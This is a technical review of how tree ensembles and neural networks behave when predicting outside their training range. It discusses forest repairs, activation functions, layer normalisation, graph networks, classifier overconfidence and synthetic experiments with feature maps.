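Boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost and LightGBM, can predict values outside the range of the training responses. Gradient boosting starts with a constant, usually the average response, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, interpret boosted trees as weighted nearest-neighbour methods too, and Curth and colleagues show that the trees' predictions are also weighted sums of the training responses. However, these weights can be negative, which allows predictions to fall outside the training range.

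Suppose a table of braking distances contains only three kinds of stop: 9 metres from 40 km/h on a dry road, 13 metres from 40 km/h on a wet road, and 35 metres from 80 km/h on a dry road. If every tree makes a single cut, boosting eventually adds 4 metres for a wet road and 26 metres for the higher speed. For a wet road at 80 km/h, a new combination, it predicts 9 + 4 + 26 = 39 metres. This equals 35 + 13 − 9, so the dry stop from 40 km/h has a weight of −1. The prediction is longer than any stop in the table, whereas a forest could predict at most 35 metres. If wet roads lengthen every stop by the same factor, the true distance is about 51 metres.

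At 200 km/h on a wet road, the boosted model still predicts 39 metres. Each of its trees predicts a constant value beyond its outermost splits, so the sum of the trees is also constant there.

Tree ensembles' prediction intervals also stop changing outside the training range, because they come from the same leaves as the predictions. In one test in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), models predicted the heating load of buildings with more glazing than any in training. The intervals of a quantile random forest and two boosted methods, LightGBM and NGBoost, contained the true value only 2% of the time. In another test, on the resistance of yacht hulls, which rises steeply at high speed, every tree-based method had 0% coverage. Across the benchmark, the width of the tree-based quantile intervals correlated only weakly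 with the size of the error (median correlations of 0.22 to 0.23), so widening them all by the same factor would not make their width a better guide to the error.

### Adding a linear trend

One repair is to fit the trend with another model and use the forest for the rest. Zhang and colleagues' regression-enhanced random forest first fits a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to zero. The user can add squares, products or other known functions of the features beforehand. A forest is then trained on the residuals, the part of each response that the lasso leaves unexplained, and the final prediction is the sum of the two models' predictions. Outside the training range, the forest's prediction becomes flat while the lasso's continues along the fitted trend. The method therefore assumes that the trend holds beyond the data and that the residuals stay as they were at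 the edge.

Zhang's group tested this on simulated data with ten features, one of which they shifted so that it was above 0.6 in about 3% of the training examples but 92% of the validation examples. The enhanced forests had much lower errors than ordinary ones for all three true functions. They also did better than the lasso alone, except when the true function was linear, where the two were almost equal. But all three functions were linear in the shifted feature, which suits the method best. The shift also stayed within the support of the training distribution, which covers every value between 0 and 1. The enhanced forests also had lower errors than ordinary ones on data about concrete mixes and Iowa corn.

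The choice of penalty is a weak point. Zhang and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, together with the forest's settings, and a large enough penalty removes the trend and leaves an ordinary forest. Because a forest can approximate a trend by itself inside the training range, penalties that give very different predictions outside that range may have similar cross-validation errors.

Local linear forests instead fit a separate line for each query. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018) designed them in *Local Linear Forests* to correct a bias that forests have even inside the training range. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) explains that when a query is near the boundary, most of its neighbours lie on the inner side, so their average is too low if the response rises towards the boundary. Fitting a line through the neighbours corrects for this.

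The method takes the forest weights wᵢ(x) for the query x and finds the values of μ and θ that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (yᵢ − μ − (xᵢ − x)θ)² + λ‖θ‖².

Here θ is the slope of the local trend, and μ is the prediction, which is the height of the line at the query. The penalty λ shrinks the slope towards zero. Friedberg and colleagues also change how the trees grow. Before each cut, they use a ridge regression to remove the linear trend from that part of the data, then choose the cut that best explains the residuals. The trees therefore use few cuts on trends that the final line can fit.

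Past the outermost cuts, the weights stop changing, so every query there gets the same line and the prediction follows it indefinitely. For y = 2x and the weights from the worked example, the line without a penalty gives exactly 20 at x = 10. A penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers this to 18.0, and a very large penalty returns it to 9.17. The table compares the repairs, all without a penalty, for y = 2x and for a second true function, y = x², on the same five inputs.

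| Prediction at x = 10 | y = 2x | y = x² |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary forest | 9.2 | 21 |
| Regression-enhanced forest, feature x only | 20 | 54 |
| Local linear forest | 20 | 66 |
| Regression-enhanced forest, features x and x² | 20 | 100 |

Both repairs are exact when the trend is linear. For the quadratic, the local line does better than the global one because it follows the steeper slope near the edge, but only the model that the user has given x² as a feature gets the right answer.

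The main theorem in *Local Linear Forests* assumes that the true function is twice continuously differentiable and shows that the estimates then converge faster than those of ordinary forests. It covers queries inside the region of the data. The simulations stay inside it as well, and there local linear forests had lower errors than ordinary ones in 17 of 18 comparisons. In one of these, Friedberg's group used 500 examples of a standard test function,

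10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

and the root-mean-square error fell from 2.36 to 2.03.

Other designs change what the leaves contain. *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)* (2025) describes a forest whose trees choose among five simple models at each step and can have linear functions in their leaves. Its trees include a guard against extrapolation, which is useful because a steep line fitted to a few points can soon reach absurd values. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* puts a Gaussian process in each leaf, a model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty. Close to the leaf's training examples, the tree predicts their average. As the query moves away, the stated uncertainty grows and the prediction shifts smoothly to that of the Gaussian process, which can continue a local trend for a while. Far from the data, the prediction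 returns to a mean function chosen before training.

### Random forest progression

Straight lines fail for curved functions, so Buriticá and Engelke fit the line on a different scale. Their random forest progression assumes, as described above, that the relationship is nearly linear at the extremes, and it applies this assumption to a single predictor.

The method first replaces each value of x and y with the value at the same percentile of a fixed Laplace distribution. In the middle of the data, the percentiles come directly from the sample. In the top and bottom tenth, they come from a fitted generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model of extreme values, so that values beyond the sample also have a percentile. An ordinary forest then supplies weights for the query, which the method uses to fit a line to the transformed data. This line estimates the median, and its slope must lie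 between −1 and 1. Finally, the method converts the prediction back to the original scale of y.

Beyond the largest observation the weights are fixed, so the prediction follows one straight line on the transformed scale. Converting back to the original scale turns this line into a curve. For example, if y = x² for positive x and there is no noise, x and y always have the same percentile. The line then has slope 1, as it would for any increasing function, and the quadratic growth comes from the longer tail of y. The method therefore depends on good estimates of the tails of both x and y. The noise also must not have a much heavier tail than the signal, or the extreme responses would mostly reflect noise.

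Buriticá and Engelke compared progression with ordinary forests, local linear forests and engression, the neural-network method of Shen and Meinshausen. They tested each method well beyond the training data on a square-root, a quadratic and a cubic function, with 1,000 training examples and 50 repetitions for each function. The ordinary forests predicted constants there. Local linear forests did much better on all three functions, but worse than progression and engression on the quadratic and the cubic. Progression and engression followed the curves about equally well, although progression overestimated the quadratic and engression made the cubic too shallow.

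For several predictors, Buriticá and Engelke assume that the response is a sum of separate functions, one per predictor. Their algorithm subtracts the estimates of all the other functions from the response, applies progression to what remains, and cycles through the predictors until the estimates settle. On a sum of a square-root and a cubic function, it had the lowest error under shifts in the mean, variance and correlation of the predictors, and the ordinary forest had the highest. They then tried the standard function from *Local Linear Forests*, which breaks the assumption because x₁ and x₂ interact. Progression and engression still did best overall, and engression led when the mean of x₃ or x₄ shifted. Local linear forests came fairly close when the shift was in x₄, whose effect is linear.

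## What neural networks predict outside their data

Outside the training range, a neural network's predictions don't have to level off as a random forest's do, and they can be far above or below any response in the data. Their behavior there depends mainly on the activation function, but also on the network's other components and the size of the inputs.

### The outermost pieces of a ReLU network

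With a single input x, a hidden unit in the first layer computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such units plus a constant, so its graph is made of straight segments with at most one kink per unit. The two end segments continue forever beyond the outermost kinks.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks with at most 12 kinks to the curve x² between −3 and 3. With 5 training points, the network used 10 kinks and had an error of 0.399. With 150 points, it used all 12 and the error fell to 0.052, so most of the gain came from placing the kinks better. Outside that range, the network has no data from which to learn where kinks are needed.

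Deeper networks with many inputs behave in the same way. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on, if its weighted sum is positive, or off, if ReLU replaces that sum with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain that while the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network reduces to

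f(x) = Vx + a,

where V and a combine the weights and constants of the units that are on. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and the number of regions is finite. A ray from the origin cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually runs out of new regions and stays in the last one. Along every ray, the predictions therefore end in a straight line, although the slope may differ from ray to ray. Convolutional layers, residual layers and max pooling, which are common in image networks, do not change this, because they are piecewise linear too.

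For a network trained on x² between −3 and 3, the rightmost segment should lie close to the tangent at x = 3, which is 6x − 9.

| x | True value x² | Tangent 6x − 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 | 38,809 |

The error is (x − 3)², which is small just past the boundary and then grows without limit. A trained network's end segment only approximates the tangent, but the curve eventually rises further and further above any straight line.

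### How soon the predictions become linear

A finite number of pieces guarantees a straight line only in the end, and the last kink could be far outside the training range. Xu and colleagues therefore studied how quickly the predictions straighten. Their Theorem 1 covers ReLU networks with two layers, trained with squared loss. In a direction v from the origin, the average slope between the points tv and (t + h)v is

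[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h.

As the distance t grows, this slope approaches a constant β_v, which depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, random starting weights of a particular scale, and infinitely small training steps. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, training a network is equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on the example x′ also changes the prediction at x. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give the trained network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, as

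E[f(x)] = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X and Y are the training inputs and responses. This is a weighted sum of training responses, as in a forest, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. For a ReLU network, Θ(x, xᵢ) grows roughly in proportion to the size of x when x is large. The weights on the training responses then grow too, and so, in general, does the prediction.

Real networks are finite, so Xu's group also trained ReLU networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Straight lines fitted to the predictions along rays outside the training range always explained more than 99% of the variance, so in practice the predictions became linear almost immediately. The networks extrapolated poorly when the true function was quadratic or a sum of cosines or square roots. With suitable settings, they did well on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which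 is linear along every ray from the origin, though not linear overall.

### When a straight line is the right continuation

If the true function is linear, a ReLU network can predict correctly at any distance from its training data. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues makes the same assumptions about width and training. If the training range also contains a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a box around the origin, the network's predictions converge to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. For d features, 2d examples are enough if the inputs are d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

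An example with one feature shows why the training data must cover every direction. Suppose the true function is y = 2x and all the training inputs are positive. A ReLU network can represent both 2x and max(0, 2x), and both fit the data perfectly. At x = −5, however, the first gives −10 and the second gives 0. Linear regression doesn't have this problem because it can represent only the first. In experiments by Xu's group, extrapolation errors were much larger when some features were always positive or one feature never varied.

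Many real features, such as speed, are never negative. Subtracting the average from each feature and from the response is a common step before training. It moves the origin to the middle of the data and can restore the condition.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two requirements for accurate extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the training data must include every piece of it. A ReLU network can represent the absolute value |x|, and it extrapolates this function with essentially no error if the training interval includes the kink at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, the data don't show where the other 47 are.

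They go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible if the model must be accurate at any distance from the training data, but a model with the wrong structure can still predict well close to the boundary. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 3 has an error of less than 1% at x = 3.3.

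### GELU networks also diverge

Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth relative called GELU, which computes xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. One might expect a GELU network to grow on one side of the data and flatten on the other, but it usually grows on both. Units with positive input weights grow to the right, and units with negative input weights grow to the left. The sum of one unit of each kind is

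xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x),

which approaches |x| in both directions.

Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Together they gave the network a slope of 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left. The network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 diverged on both sides. The other ended training with only positive input weights, so it levelled off on the left.

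The GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did up to x = 6, so a plot of only that range would make GELU look like a partial solution.

### Tanh and sigmoid networks level off

Tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped activation functions that level off, tanh at −1 and 1 and sigmoid at 0 and 1. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that the output of a network with either activation and a single input x approaches a constant as x goes to plus or minus infinity.

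The proof works layer by layer. A unit in the first layer applies the activation to z = wx + b, which grows in size with x unless w is zero. For tanh, the unit's output is within 2e^(−2|z|) of its limit, so every unit in the first layer approaches a constant exponentially fast. The second layer then receives nearly constant inputs, so its outputs are nearly constant too, and the same holds for each later layer. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) had already shown that tanh networks with any number of inputs approach a constant along every ray, and that this constant can differ between rays.

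Dakhmouche and Gorji write in their main text that the convergence happens at the border of the training range, but their proof covers only the limit as x goes to infinity. The speed of convergence depends on the weights. For example, a unit that computes tanh(0.1x) has a limit of 1 but has reached only 0.76 at x = 10.

The final constant may also be far from the last responses in the data. On the x² task, Rocha's sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training responses stopped at 9. The network's output has to rise steeply at the boundary to fit the curve, and it keeps rising until the units saturate. A forest trained on the same data would stay at or below 9.

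A flat continuation is accurate when the true function also levels off. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate the tanh function well if the training range is wide enough, but not the other functions they tried. They also found that two-layer networks with quadratic activations extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking more quadratic layers produces polynomials of higher degree.

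Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute poor extrapolation to a lack of variety in a network's building blocks, which they measure by the differential equations the blocks satisfy. They therefore built a network as a weighted sum of sigmoid subnetworks of different depths, which satisfy equations of different orders. The table gives the mean squared errors of this network and a standard one on data outside the training range, averaged over several widths of the test window.

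| True function | Standard network | Mixed depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The mixed network did much better on the sine but about four times worse on tanh, where levelling off is correct. On electricity data, it reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest test window, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. All its units are sigmoids, so it must also become constant eventually, and mixing depths can therefore help only over a limited distance.

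### Layer normalisation

The outputs of a ReLU network can also level off if it contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If a large input becomes ten times larger, the values in the layer grow about tenfold, but the normalised values barely change. For any fixed weights, the outputs of a network like those above are therefore bounded if every signal passes through a normalisation layer.

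For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, Ziomek and colleagues prove that one normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction over random starting weights within a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training data. They also prove that, for ReLU networks without normalisation, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit. The bound relies on the training process, because even a network with normalisation can have other weights that fit the same data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs.

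The experiments used finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. On a sine, a straight line and a quadratic, the networks without normalisation continued the local trend from the edge of the training data, while those with normalisation soon levelled off. Normalisation therefore made the predictions wrong for the straight line, where continuing the trend was correct.

Normalisation did help on a protein dataset, where the models predicted a measure of structural deviation. Ziomek's group trained them on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. The ordinary network scored 0.31 and XGBoost's boosted trees 0.27. All the methods scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on held-back smaller proteins, so the usual test showed little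 of this difference. The ordinary network made more extreme predictions for large proteins, which probably explains much of its extra error.

### Periodic activations

None of these activations can continue a sine wave indefinitely, because a wave neither follows a straight line nor settles at a constant. Using the sine itself as the activation gives the network a periodic form, but such networks are hard to train. Training follows the local slope of the loss, and the sine's rises and falls create many poor solutions from which every small change makes the loss worse. Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation called Snake,

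x + sin²(ax)/a,

which repeats a wave of adjustable frequency but never decreases. They proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line. In one experiment, a Snake network trained on a sine wave continued it with the right frequency and a slightly wrong height.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested Snake and several other periodic activations on a broader set of signals and found that they consistently failed to extrapolate, whether the frequency setting was fixed or learned during training. In Snake networks, training often raised the frequency so far that the activation became almost linear, which was enough to fit the training points but not to continue the wave.

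Belcak and Wattenhofer found that even a single Snake unit was difficult to train. They generated a signal from one unit with a = 1 and trained another to match it, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs found the true value. Recurrent networks that predicted each value from the preceding ones did better than the periodic activations, although their predictions got worse farther from the training data. The best results came from training populations of simple networks, each with a different estimate of the period.

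### Graph networks with the right operation built in

Some neural networks do extrapolate well on nonlinear tasks, and Xu and colleagues use graph neural networks to explain why. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. A graph neural network stores numbers for each node and repeatedly uses a small MLP to update them from the numbers of neighbouring nodes.

One task is to find the shortest route from a starting town to every other town. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating the update

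d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u, and d_k(u) is the shortest distance to u using at most k roads. If two neighbouring towns are 30 and 50 km from the start, and their roads to u are 40 and 10 km long, the update gives the smaller of 70 and 60.

A graph network can take the minimum over neighbours as a fixed operation. Its MLP then only has to learn to add two numbers, a linear task on which it can extrapolate. More commonly, the network sums over neighbours, and its MLPs have to learn the nonlinear part. They can approximate it inside the training range, but their predictions become linear outside that range.

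Xu's group tested this on graphs with new sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features. Outside the training range, networks with a built-in minimum predicted shortest paths much better than networks that used sums, although the gap was smaller inside that range. A built-in maximum similarly helped networks find the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph. The group also proved that, for this task, an infinitely wide network with the built-in maximum learns the correct function if the training graphs are varied enough. Rings alone are not varied enough, because every node in a ring has two neighbours.

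A feature map can also put the nonlinearity into the inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the displacement between each pair of bodies, multiplied by one body's mass and divided by the cube of the distance, so the network had only linear steps to learn. All these successes depend on someone knowing which operation the task needs.

In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result that does not require infinite width. They add a penalty to the training loss for each non-zero weight and use a small, specially chosen set of training graphs. A network that fits these graphs with as few non-zero weights as possible must carry out K steps of Bellman-Ford exactly. If a network's loss is within a small enough ε of the lowest possible value, each distance it predicts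 on a graph of any size is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct K-step distance, where M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that can be reached from the start.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a low loss, so Nerem and colleagues tested whether it does for two steps. They replaced the penalty on the number of non-zero weights with one on the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to minimise. On new graphs with up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. When they applied each trained network three times in a row to random graphs with 1,000 nodes, to cover six steps, the errors were 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it. Both networks had the minimum built in, so building in the right operation was not enough to ensure that the MLPs learned exact addition.

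### Why a classifier can be almost certain far from its data

A neural classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_k(x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x)).

Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence, the largest probability it assigns to any class, approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. Far enough out, each class score changes linearly with distance. The class whose score has the largest slope eventually has the highest score, and its odds against every other class grow exponentially. For example, if two classes start with equal scores that rise by 1.0 and 0.9 per unit of distance, the confidence is about 73% after 10 units, 99.3% after 50 and 99.995% after 100.

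The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires that input values can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to valid images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

In one test, Hein's group multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers projected them back into it, at least 98.7% still gave a confidence above 95%.

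Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on unscaled noise. Even the lower two figures are far above 10%, which would represent complete uncertainty among ten classes.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give equal probabilities to noise images and to the most misleading variations of them. This brought the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise down to 10% and raised its median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3. The training could not remove the problem at unlimited distance, because the network still consisted of linear pieces. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the class probabilities become equal far from the data, because its units respond only to inputs near stored points.

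### Why other networks retreat to a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as image and text inputs become less like the training data, neural networks' predictions often move towards the best constant prediction. This is the single output that minimises the average training loss when the input is ignored. For squared loss, it is the average training response. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data.

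Kang's group trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets. The shifted test inputs included sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, skin lesions from patients in other countries and product reviews by other users. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The better this classifier performed, the closer the original network's predictions usually were to the best constant.

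Networks that predicted both an average and a spread gave a larger spread on shifted inputs, so outputs do not all shrink towards zero. The evidence from product reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have exaggerated the trend.

One proposed explanation has two parts. First, during training, the weights of each layer align with a few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values. The signal shrinks further from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants b, which are the same for every input. Second, these constants alone produce something close to the best constant prediction.

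Measurements on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support both parts. As Kang's group rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining constant terms gave an output close to the best constant prediction. They found similar trends in networks with and without normalisation layers, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

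The theory covers the simpler case of deep ReLU classifiers with two classes, inputs of limited size, and no added constants except possibly in the last layer. It shows that training leads to weights that pass on a strong signal only if the features lie close to a narrow set of directions, but it does not prove that unfamiliar inputs miss those directions. The constant in the last layer matches the best constant prediction only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

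Even with images, predictions don't always move toward the best constant. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved away from that constant. The same happened in an age-prediction task when they added impulse noise, which sharply changes scattered pixels, to images of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both cases, the signal inside the network became stronger.

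The constant that a network's predictions approach on unfamiliar inputs depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues used a ten-class task with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network that predicts the reward of each action, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstains when its predictions are close to that constant. An ordinary classifier whose predictions approach the class frequencies still picks a class. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and received more reward than the ordinary classifier.

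The results of Hein and Kang are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a large number strengthens the signal in every layer, while blurring or redrawing the image can weaken the signal even if the overall size of those values stays about the same. The network in Kang's theory shows both effects. It can give a small output for an unfamiliar input of limited size, but without added constants, doubling any input exactly doubles the output.

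Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, such as those they trained on x². They consider predictions that revert to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling prediction than an absurd one.

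## Experiments where the true law is known

When researchers generate data from a known formula, they can compute the correct answer at any input, however far outside the training range, and so measure the exact error of every prediction. They can also change the features, the model or the noise one at a time. Field data rarely allow this, because measurements from outside the training range are scarce and several conditions usually change together. But researchers cannot learn from a synthetic test how often real problems resemble the chosen formula. They also tend to choose laws whose best features they already know, so these tests measure how much the right features help but give little idea of how hard those features would be to find.

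### One wave, two sets of features

Aguilar and colleagues trained an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on 128 noise-free points from the sine function between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% inside that range, but it failed between π and 3π. An identical network trained on two Fourier features, sin x and cos x, instead of x itself had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the training range.

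They ran the same comparison on two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN is a network for tables. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that its developers trained it on a large collection of artificial datasets. Users supply their own training table as context for each prediction. TimesFM is a forecasting model that continues a series of numbers.

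| Model | Error outside the range, raw input | Error outside the range, Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The features help because (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π give the same point. The training range covers the circle exactly once, so every test input maps to a point among the training points, and the model only has to interpolate between them.

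This test is easy with these features, since one of them, sin x, is the target function, and their period is exactly right. A harder example from the same group is sin(x)cos(2x), with the sines and cosines of x and 2x as features. This function equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of the features gives sin 3x. Ordinary least squares therefore had an error of about 82% outside the training range. An MLP, which can combine the features nonlinearly, had an error of 2.5%.

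TimesFM had an error of 8.9% on the raw series, but it forecast nearly the same wave when Aguilar's group gave it points from the degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which is almost indistinguishable from the sine between −π and π. The error of this second forecast was 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% measured against the polynomial that had produced the data. Pretraining had apparently biased TimesFM towards continuations that repeat, which suits the sine but not the polynomial. Fourier features build in the same assumption of repetition, and the models that used them also have errors of 99.8% if the polynomial is the true law.

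### A correct feature map with the wrong model

Aguilar and colleagues next used the power law x² and the exponential 4^(x−1). They are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.26 in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The training data were 150 points between 1 and 2 with a noise of 0.2, and the test range ran from 2 to 10.

Taking logarithms turns each law into a straight line. For the power law, log y = 2 log x, so both the input and the response need a logarithm. For the exponential, log y is a linear function of x, so only the response needs one. The table gives the errors in the test range for data from each law.

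| Model | Transformation | True law x² | True law 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | log x, log y | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Least squares | x, log y | over 9,999% | 12.8% |
| MLP | log x, log y | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| MLP | x, log y | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| TabPFN | log x, log y | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| TabPFN | x, log y | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| TimesFM | log x, log y | 28.3% | 99.7% |
| TimesFM | x, log y | over 9,999% | 29.6% |

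Least squares extrapolates well only with the right transformation. Its error inside the training range was lower with the right transformation than with the wrong one (1.0% against 3.2% for the power law), but that didn't show how far apart the two fits would be at x = 10. Even with the right transformation, the exponential is harder to extrapolate. An error of 0.02 in the fitted slope changes the prediction at x = 10 by almost 20% for the exponential and by about 4% for the power law, because x = 10 is much further from the training data in x than in log x.

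The MLP and TabPFN did badly with either transformation. Unlike the Fourier features, a logarithm does not move the test inputs into the training range. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test, so the model still has to extrapolate, though now along a straight line. Least squares continues a straight line by construction, while a tanh network levels off. For the power law, predicting 4 everywhere, the highest noise-free response in the training data, would give an error of about 90%, so errors of around 85% mean that the predictions hardly rose beyond the training range. A ReLU network would probably do better on the transformed data, since its predictions continue in straight lines.

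Like least squares, TimesFM makes moderate errors with the right transformation and enormous ones with the wrong one. This suggests that its forecasts depend roughly linearly on the extra features.

Whether a feature map is correct therefore depends on the model used with it. If the features map the test inputs back into the training range, any model that can represent the function and interpolates well will work. If they only make the relationship linear, the model must also continue a straight line beyond the training range.

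Aguilar's group found the same in a simulated chemical reaction between two substances with concentrations x₁ and x₂. Under the law of mass action, the reaction rate is proportional to the product of the concentrations, and each concentration changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = F − Bxᵢ − Rxᵢxⱼ,

where F is the inflow, B sets the outflow and R sets the speed of the reaction. Both concentrations lay between 0.4 and 1.2 in training. The test covered the rest of the square from 0 to 2. With 1, xᵢ and xᵢxⱼ as features, the law is a weighted sum, so least squares recovered F, B and R to machine precision and made no error outside the range. An MLP with the same features had an error of 16.9% there, compared with 24.4% for an MLP with raw concentrations. Inside the range, the order of the two networks was the reverse, with errors of 1.4% and 0.5%.

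### Partly wrong features

A user's features will probably be only roughly right. Aguilar and colleagues tested this case on functions of several inputs, with period 2π in each. The exact feature map takes the sine and cosine of every input, which places each example on a torus, the many-dimensional version of a circle. They trained MLPs on 4,096 examples from one period and shifted the test inputs by a full period.

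With two inputs, the root-mean-square error outside the training range grew steadily as the frequency became less accurate. It was 0.008 with the exact frequency, 0.052 with a frequency 2% too low, 0.130 at 5% and 0.258 at 10%. Raw inputs gave 0.554, and predicting the mean everywhere would have given 0.369. A frequency 10% too low was therefore still much better than no features. But inside the training range, the network with that frequency had an error of 0.004, slightly lower than with the exact one, so the mistake would not have shown up on an ordinary test set.

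With four inputs, the group gave the correct sine and cosine features for only some of them and left the others raw.

| Inputs with correct features | Error outside the range |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.353 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.503 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.599 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.535 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.009 |

Correct features for three of the four inputs gave a larger error than no features. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the inputs multiply one another in this function, so an error in one distorts the contribution of the rest. This explains why partial features did not help, but not fully why they increased the error. Perhaps the network's output kept varying strongly with the inputs that had features, while the raw inputs shifted it to the wrong part of the function. Only the complete feature map had a lower error than always predicting the mean, which would have given 0.246.

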